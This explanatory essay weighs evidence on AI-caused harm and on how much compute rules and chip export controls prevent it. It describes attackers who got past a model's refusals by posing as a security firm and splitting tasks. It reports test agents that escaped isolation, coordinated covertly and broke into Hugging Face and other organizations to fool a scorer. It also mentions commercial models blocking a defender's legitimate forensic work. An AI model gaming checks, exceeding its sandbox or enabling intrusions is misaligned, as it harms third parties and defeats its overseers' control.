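In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organizations and broke into "a handful". The hackers told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them.

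AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone ordering them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

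Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents had broken in to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

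Other developers then reported similar accidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

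California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* lists some of the others, which allegedly involved the Wikimedia Foundation, a code repository and Australian government websites. The known Australian cases include access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

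### How much harm anyone measured

Anthropic gave no loss figure for the espionage campaign. Stolen information is hard to value, because the victim still has it and the damage depends on what the thief does with the copy.

More is known about the damage at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. The company later said the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read.

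Hugging Face didn't say what the attack cost, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. No reported harm from these intrusions comes close to the deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage that California and New York require for an event to count as a catastrophe.

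The agent's access to the Medicare portal alone is weak evidence of harm. An investigator would also need to know whether the agent opened or changed anyone's records, and whether the pages it reached were meant to be private.

These intrusions are better evidence of potential harm than of actual harm. AISI's simulated company network had no defenders, but Hugging Face had a security team, and the agents still gained administrator-level control of several groups of its servers while trying to cheat on a test. An attacker with the same access and a different aim might have altered software that many other companies download. But the agents' success rate is unknown, because nobody has published how many systems they tried and failed to enter.

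### What would have happened without the model

The espionage group had money and professional staff, so it could probably have carried out some of the intrusions without AI. If it could have attacked 10 organizations by hand in the time it took to attack 30 with Claude, and each attack was equally likely to succeed, Claude would account for two-thirds of the intrusions. If the group would otherwise have hired enough hackers to attack all 30, Claude would account for none of the intrusions and would only have saved the group money.

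Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. The model sent several requests a second at its peak, which no person could do, but ordinary scanning software is also faster than a person. Most of the tools were freely available security programs. The model's reports also exaggerated its findings and sometimes included false ones, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to run such campaigns. That may be true, but this campaign is weak evidence for it because the group behind it was experienced.

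No person was trying to break into Hugging Face, so this attack would not have happened without the agents. Accidents are easier to attribute to AI than misuse is, because misuse involves a human attacker who might have succeeded without AI. But the flaws in Hugging Face's software already existed, and someone else might eventually have exploited them.

AI also helped the defense. Hugging Face found the intrusion by using a language model to sort its security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Without capable models, this attack would not have happened, but Hugging Face would also have been slower to understand an attack by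 people.

### Whether a compute rule would have prevented it

Outsiders can't tell whether the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic didn't name the version of Claude that the spies used. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which doesn't specify its training compute.

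California's law applies to developers, however, and it covers any company that has trained a model above the threshold. If the estimate of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, the law covered OpenAI when it took effect in January 2026, six months before the attack. In that case, the law applied to the right company but didn't prevent the harm, though it may have prevented other incidents that nobody heard about. The state is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, and neither claim depends on how much compute the company used.

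The four instruments of compute governance would have affected the cases differently.

| Rule | Espionage campaign | Intrusions during tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Little effect, because a regulator would learn about the model but not about its users | Some effect if the developer also had to isolate and monitor its tests |
| Identity checks on people who rent chips | Little effect, because the hackers used accounts with an AI service and had no need to rent chips | No effect, because the developers ran the tests themselves |
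| Export controls on chips | Little effect, because the spies used an American company's service | No effect, because the developers were American |
| Cap on training | Effective only if it was low enough to prevent the model and any good substitute | Effective only if it was low enough to prevent the models |

A compute cap that prevented either the espionage or the accidents would also have prevented every other use of those models. To prevent the espionage, it would have had to stop a model that was already in public use in 2025.

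Better containment would have been a much narrower remedy for the accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had built a new board.

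OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The company has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also blames the test conditions. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

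Detecting an escape doesn't necessarily stop it. California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened.

These cases therefore support rules on how developers isolate and monitor powerful models, including models they never release. A regulator could use compute to help decide which developers must follow such rules. The isolation and monitoring themselves would prevent the harm, and a smaller developer with an equally capable model would need them just as much.

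### Harm from small and old models

Some of the clearest harms come from models far below any compute threshold. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of real women and children without their consent. The victims are identifiable and their distress is real, though nobody can measure it in dollars. Such fakes existed before AI, but making a convincing one took skill and time, whereas a generator can make one from an ordinary photograph in seconds.

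The compute involved is small. According to its model card, Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, took 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision usual in training. Even at that full speed, the total would have been

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is about a sixtieth of the European threshold and a six-hundredth of the American one. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover such models would bring in a great many harmless ones, and would do nothing about the copies already on people's computers. A law against making or sharing the images applies whatever model someone used.

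Those who proposed compute thresholds were mostly worried about catastrophes, so by their standard the thresholds can succeed without preventing these images. But if most of the incidents recorded in a given year involved small image and voice models, a rise in the total number of incidents would not be a reason to regulate the largest training runs.

### What incident databases can show

Two public collections try to record harms from AI systematically. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news articles from around the world about AI incidents and hazards.

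Incident records and crime figures are useful for identifying the kinds of harm that have occurred. One well-documented case can show that a harm is possible, and several similar cases can reveal a weakness that a developer should fix. The records and figures are much less useful for measuring how common a harm is or whether AI has increased it.

Most recorded incidents come from press coverage. Journalists report new and surprising events, so the first fraud with a cloned voice gets more attention than the thousandth. Companies and victims also keep many incidents to themselves. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but the state says the company told investigators about more than 80. If both numbers are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases. The figures are for losses of control, not successful attacks.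 OpenAI told NPR that the suit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

Even a published incident report may not identify the model involved or its training compute. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it didn't know which model was behind it. The public learned only because OpenAI came forward on July 21. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home has no reason to come forward, so a database might never connect the crime to a particular model or an amount of training compute.

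The databases also don't measure how often people use AI, so their counts can't show whether incidents per use are rising or falling. If recorded incidents rose from 100 to 300 in a year, incidents per use would have fallen by 40% if use grew fivefold, but tripled if use stayed the same.

The databases also lack a comparison group. They include a fraud committed with a cloned voice but leave out similar frauds by people who imitated the voice themselves. A researcher can't estimate marginal risk from the AI cases alone, because some of the fraudsters would have committed the crime without AI.

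According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, look for the root cause, and check whether the developer's remedy addresses it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones first to give the public the basic facts. These investigations would help people judge whether a rule could have prevented a given incident, but they wouldn't supply the missing denominator needed to calculate how often incidents occur.

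### Why the effect of AI is lost in crime figures

Crime totals avoid some of these problems, since they include crimes committed without AI and don't depend on press coverage. Anterola and colleagues start their estimates from a 2026 figure for global damage from cybercrime. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who produced that figure, put the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined data from a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity.

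Losses reported to the police are far smaller. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. The total is 3.3% of the global estimate, but this isn't the share of cybercrime that people report, because the FBI mostly hears from Americans and the global estimate also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them.

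If AI raised global cybercrime damage by 10%, the increase would be $50 billion a year. That would be a very large harm, but the 90% interval for the damage estimate is $900 billion wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate has a standard deviation of about $274 billion. The difference between two years with independent errors of that size has a standard deviation of √2 × 274, or about $387 billion. The estimate would have to rise by about $760 billion for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The figures are therefore compatible both with AI having added nothing to cybercrime and with it having added 10%.

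Repeating the same survey every year would measure the trend better than this calculation suggests, because a survey that always misses half the losses would understate the total but might still give the right percentage change. Even a precise trend wouldn't show what caused it. Losses reported to the FBI were $12.5 billion in 2023 and about a third higher in 2024, while the number of complaints fell slightly. AI may have contributed to the increase, but so may a few very large thefts or a change in who files complaints.

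The global estimate counts spending on defense, so it would rise if companies bought more security software out of fear of AI, even if crime stayed the same. Because it excludes the theft of intellectual property, it would also miss much of the harm from a campaign like the one Anthropic reported. Researchers would learn more by investigating how attackers used AI in a random sample of attacks, although they would still have to estimate what those attackers would have done without it.

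### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No publicly known AI incident has yet met the definition of catastrophe in the California and New York laws. Skeptics can fairly cite this as evidence, but three years without such an event is weaker evidence than it might seem.

If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3r). Setting this equal to 5% gives

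r = ln(20) / 3 ≈ 1.0.

Three years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Much lower rates fit the evidence better than one a year does.

| True average rate | Chance of none in 3 years | Chance of none in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 3 years | 37% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 years | 74% | 37% |
| 1 in 30 years | 90% | 72% |
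| 1 in 100 years | 97% | 90% |

Someone who thought a rate of one catastrophe every ten years was as likely as a rate of one every 100 years should now give the higher rate a probability of 43% instead of 50%. That is a very small change for a policy intended to prevent rare disasters, and which of the two rates is correct could decide whether an expensive rule is worthwhile.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2023. If the rate doubled each year, the three years would amount to only 1.75 years at the latest rate (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), and the upper limit for the most recent year would be 3.0/1.75, or about 1.7 catastrophes. Better defenses, however, could lower the rate.

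During these years, developers blocked dangerous requests, closed attackers' accounts and kept some models from the public. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore evidence only of how safe the world is with those precautions.

A count of serious attempts, like a longer record, would make the absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe more informative. If 300 groups had tried to cause a catastrophe with AI and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 1%. If nobody had tried, the absence would be no evidence of whether an attempt would succeed. Companies that host their own models could count the attempts they detect, but nobody can do so for open-weight models running on private computers.

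Near misses would help as well, because they are more common than catastrophes. None of the 80 or so losses of control at OpenAI caused a catastrophe, which would put the chance per case below about 4% if all were equally dangerous. The danger probably varied widely, so investigators would need to grade each case by the access the agents gained and what stopped them. A fall in the number of serious cases could then show that safety measures were working long before anyone could detect a change in the rate of catastrophes. This requires a fairly complete count, which voluntary disclosure has not provided but mandatory incident reporting might.

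People would also have to recognize an AI-caused catastrophe when it happened. If investigators identified the role of AI in only half of such events, the upper limit on their rate after three years would be two a year instead of one. A large cyberattack would be hard to miss, but the attackers might easily hide a model's role in planning it.

Finally, the absence of a catastrophe counts for more against a prediction that someone made in advance. Anyone who gave a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 would have good reason to reconsider if none occurred. Three years without one would hardly affect a forecast of a catastrophe in the next 30 years, since even if that forecast is right, the first three years should pass without one 90% of the time.

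## Risk models and expert estimates

Analysts can't count disasters that haven't happened, so they break a possible disaster into parts, such as how often people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and estimate each part. They get some of the numbers from crime statistics and tests of AI models, and experts have to guess the rest.

### The formula and how analysts fill it in

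Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that each one succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the result with AI (marked 1 below) minus the result without it (marked 0), added up over every kind of attack:

ΔE[H] = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

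Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI leads to 1,500 attempts and 12% of them succeed, the harm is $180 million, so AI adds $80 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $50 million and the higher success rate alone $20 million. The other $10 million comes from the higher success rate applying to the extra attempts too.

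Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for producing such an estimate.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
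3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using crime records, past cases and an expert reviewer.
4. Choose measurable signs of what a model can do. In practice these are mostly test scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The output is a range, which supports claims such as "a 90% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

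The fifth step is the weakest because no formula connects a test score to a crime rate. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal gang is to develop a certain kind of malware with a model, given the hardest coding task the model can reliably solve. The expert has to imagine everything else such a model could do. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

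### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues applied a simpler version of this method to cybercrime. They used single numbers instead of ranges and supplied most of the numbers themselves instead of asking a panel. They started from the estimate of $500 billion in yearly damage, divided it among ten kinds of attack, and asked how much the harm would increase if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

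For phishing that steals passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assumed that AI would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the additional attempts would succeed:

16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The table groups their ten kinds of attack into four.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
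|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks by elite groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The first two rows, which cover common fraud and malware, account for 73% of the added harm. Anterola and colleagues think defenders already use AI most effectively against these harms, but the model includes no benefit to defenders from AI. If better defenses canceled 25% of the added harm in those two rows, the total would fall to $55.5 billion. Canceling 50% would reduce it to $43.1 billion, 75% to $30.7 billion, and all of it to $18.25 billion.

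These figures look more precise than they are. Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all the inputs are the authors' assumptions, as they acknowledge. They set the baseline numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the 73% share reflects their choices rather than a finding about crime.

For large companies, they used a success rate of 60%, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated network that had no defenders. They also calculated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4%, and they don't resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would cut the third row from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

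The total could also be too low because it counts only the additional attempts that AI makes possible and leaves out any help AI gives existing criminals. If every existing attacker in the first three rows also reached the success rates assumed for AI-assisted attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

Anterola and colleagues firmly endorse only one conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds whether the baseline is $100 billion (AI adds $13.6 billion) or $1 trillion (AI adds $135.8 billion). The conclusion is robust because the threshold is low. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any noticeable increase in cybercrime would exceed it. But their risk model assumes that AI increases cybercrime, so it gives someone who doubts this no reason to believe it.

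Their other conclusions depend more on the assumptions. They estimate that giving the model only to vetted customers would add $0.32 billion a year in harm, but they have no measurements of how well vetting keeps criminals out. They treat the figure as a target for auditors. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to show that its restrictions reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

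### What the cyber model implies for compute rules

On these assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because it would help just as much with phishing and common malware. A rule that kept only the best hacking models from the public would therefore prevent at most $18 billion of the $67.9 billion. If weaker models help ordinary criminals as much as Anterola and colleagues assume, the rest would come from models that many developers can already build.

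The model also provides very little information about the catastrophes that the California and New York laws define. In the model, only two of the ten kinds of attack, both by the most skilled groups, cause more than $1 billion of harm per success on average. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would add few such attempts and that nearly all would fail, since they require rare access and long periods of stealth. Multiplying their numbers gives one additional success about every 380 years.

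That result is fragile too. Their assumptions also give about 0.35 additional successful attacks a year on software suppliers, with an average harm of $500 million. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, AI would cause an additional billion-dollar attack about every 29 years. The laws address the worst cases, and an average can't show how often those occur. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method. Because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, the total is probably too low when a few enormous events cause much of the harm. They recommend modeling those events separately.

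The baseline implies that, without help from AI, about seven attacks a year would each cost $3 billion or more. That is hard to reconcile with the public record, in which attacks of that size are rare.

### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological attacks but declined to calculate a total. Investigators can observe cybercrime attempts, successes and losses, however imperfectly, and correct a bad estimate. There have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can state their guesses more carefully, but they have no record of attacks to test them against.

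Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole process, that independent groups have validated, and that the best models haven't already mastered, but found none. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results came without error ranges, so these differences may be due to chance.

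An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of completing the attack is the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance of passing the second given success at the first, and so on. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Planning | Materials | Production | Release | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
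| AI also doubles success in production | 100% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 500 |
| AI makes planning certain and reveals two more ways to get materials | 100% | 27% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 370 |

Perfect information about planning can at most double the overall chance of success here, because half of attackers could already plan successfully. Most attackers still fail at the physical stages, however good the model's advice is. This is a reason to worry less about chatbots, and it fits the laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices get further but didn't help more of them finish.

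Alternative routes make that less reassuring. In the last row, an attacker can try three ways of getting materials, each with a 10% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If novices would have known only one of the three without AI, the model's information makes a complete attack more than five times as likely, even though no single route became easier. The calculation assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If the same lack of skill would cause all three to fail, the increase would be smaller.

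Differences between attackers can matter even more. Suppose nine in ten groups have a 1% chance of passing each of two stages, and the tenth has a 50% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 5.9%, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.35%. The true average chance of passing both stages is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because the groups that pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error by asking about one type of attacker at a time and only about those who have passed the earlier stages, though this question is harder for an expert to answer.

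The physical barriers may also get weaker. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that design gene-editing experiments and others that guide laboratory work through smart glasses and robots. None of these systems has carried out a complete attack, but they could make it possible for a model to teach or perform some manual skills. An estimate that assumes the physical stages will always be hard would then be out of date, even if chatbots could provide no more information than before.

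### What a panel of cyber experts estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a version of the Delphi method, in which each made estimates alone, discussed the disagreements with the group, and then revised their own numbers. The discussion lets experts correct misunderstandings, and the individual estimates make it harder for one confident person to decide the result.

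The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the other quantities have no upper limit. They also disagreed more about the effects of more capable models, so the estimates are least certain for the future models that a compute rule would most affect.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers had a language model play several cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that had both kinds of estimate, the model's probabilities were similar to the human panel's, but it often predicted much smaller increases in attacks and damage. Its estimates were also more confident. Because one model played all the simulated experts, their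 answers are not independent, and agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. AI raised both the number of attacks and their success rate. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the results as a demonstration of the method and a starting point for argument.

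### What experts expect about epidemics

The main numbers for biological risks come from surveys in which experts directly estimate the chance of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, and with certain safeguards in place.

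| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A 0.3% chance of an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people would correspond to 300 expected deaths in the year, and a 1.5% chance to 1,500. The real numbers would be higher, because 100,000 was only the minimum death toll in the question. By the experts' estimates, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths.

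These safeguards are protection against users who try to get around a model's refusals, a requirement to keep the parameters of frontier models private, and screening of synthetic DNA companies' customers and orders. None of them limits compute. A compute threshold could help define which models' parameters must stay private, but the survey doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from that requirement.

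Two of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median estimate is higher for a model that can match virologists on a written test than for one that has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, even though the second is much more alarming. The difference is small and may only reflect how people answer unfamiliar questions, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of a quarter of a percentage point.

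### How the estimates compare with what happened

Most of the survey's participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers for that scenario imply that experts should have raised their estimate of the yearly risk to about 1.5%.

They don't seem to have done so. The same institute ran its survey about the laboratory trial after o3's result, and the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical ability don't reliably predict what they will believe once it exists, perhaps because a test result looks less frightening when nothing else has changed.

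In that second survey, the forecasters expected far more novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks than did. In these two cases, experts underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test and overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. A risk model that predicts laboratory success from test scores could therefore be wrong even if it forecast the scores perfectly.

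The disappointing result changed the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues report that, of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the forecasters roughly doubled their estimate. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the success rate, because the question also covered laboratory accidents, and helping novices would barely change the risk from accidents or skilled attackers.

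The forecasters behind the median also disagreed widely. Before they learned the trial's results, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed afterward, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results. They may have converged because they learned something or because they copied each other, and only learning would make the new median more accurate.

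Events will not soon show whether the annual risk is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely under either estimate (97% or 86%). Accurate forecasts about laboratory trials are some evidence of good judgment, and the forecasters who did best on the trial gave a lower outbreak risk than the rest, 0.18% at first and 0.10% after seeing the results. But there were only 15 of them, and skill at predicting experiments may not carry over to predicting terrorism.

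Cyber estimates are easier to check, at least in principle. Murray and colleagues tested an expert reviewer by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, and he objected to all three. He could spot planted errors in estimates about a world without AI, but this does not show that anyone can predict the effect of AI. The researchers would like to publish predictions before future uplift trials and compare them with the results. One of their models predicts that once AI systems master a certain test of finding and exploiting software flaws, ransomware attempts per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice.

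Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because models, criminals and defenses all change at once. Total cybercrime damage would be even less informative, because the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate would increase it by 14%, which is too little to detect in the global estimates.

### Whether an uncertain number is better than none

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are not based on data. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of thousands of similar houses, and an engineer can calculate the chance that a bridge will fail from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither records of similar events nor a tested theory of how they happen. An estimate of 0.3% is therefore an expert's impression written as a number, and a government that treats it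 like an insurer's figure overestimates its reliability.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a related criticism of the research on biological risk, finding much of it speculative or limited in its methods. The trials of 2025 and 2026 have since improved the evidence on how much AI helps people with particular tasks, but they provide no data on how many people would attempt an attack, which the formula needs just as much.

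The modelers reply that vague language has the same problem but makes it harder to see. A prediction that AI will increase cybercrime tenfold can be proved wrong if damage stays the same, while a prediction of a "significant" increase can hardly be proved wrong. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may find that one expects ten attackers a year and the other 1,000, and they can then look for evidence about the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues add that risk assessment in nuclear power and aviation also moved gradually from verbal to numerical judgments.

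This is a good defense of building risk models and publishing their assumptions, but it doesn't justify relying on the totals. The argument that a number can be proved wrong applies much better to cybercrime, where new evidence appears regularly, than to epidemics, where it may not appear for decades. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited, because nuclear engineers can combine expert judgment with measured failure rates for pumps and valves, while no comparable figures exist for terrorists.

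The most useful results for deciding on a compute rule are those that hold across a wide range of assumptions. The cyber model supports some such results, such as that its total depends heavily on common fraud. For biology, analysts can calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a given rule to be worth its cost, so they don't have to defend a single probability.

Koessler and colleagues warn of a further problem if a government made the totals binding: fixed risk limits may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company could do this without lying. In the cyber model, two defensible ways of estimating one success rate gave 60% and 8.4%. A company that could release its AI model only if the expected harm stayed below a limit would have good reason to choose 8.4%.

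## What compute rules achieve and what they cost

Even if we knew exactly how much harm AI causes, we still wouldn't know how much of it a compute rule prevents. The natural test is to compare places that have the rule with similar places that don't. Almost no such comparisons are possible for compute governance, because the rules are few and recent and developers sell the same models everywhere. A company that tests a model more carefully to comply with California law will probably release the same model in Texas. If it does, a comparison of the two states would find no difference, even if the law had prevented harm in both.

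It can even be unclear whether a rule was ever applied. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip export controls, in January 2025. The Commerce Department rescinded it in November 2026 and said it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A study comparing the years before and after January 2025 would have measured the effect of an unenforced rule.

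The controls on chip exports to China, in force since October 2022, are the best case to study because they have run the longest. Analysts judge them by the number of advanced chips in China, the amount of smuggling, what companies say about shortages, and the quality of Chinese models, but none of these is a measure of harm. The controls also differ in purpose from the threshold laws. American officials mainly want to hold back China's military and keep a technological lead, and they can count a lead as a success even if it prevents no accident or terrorist attack.

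### How many chips the controls keep out

American chip policy has changed several times. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind the company's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January 2026 licensing rule limited shipments to China to half the quantity that American customers received and required the chips to pass independent tests in the United States, among other conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

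Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The article also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the conditions on the sales. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200 chips in October even though it was on a US export blacklist.

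China then restricted imports of the chips that the US had approved. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The halt may not be permanent, because Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive after a brief resignation.

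China refused the 600,000 chips that the United States had licensed, so they would be absent from mainland China even if the United States had denied the licenses. The number of chips in the country is therefore a poor measure of American policy, and crediting American controls with every missing chip would overstate their effect.

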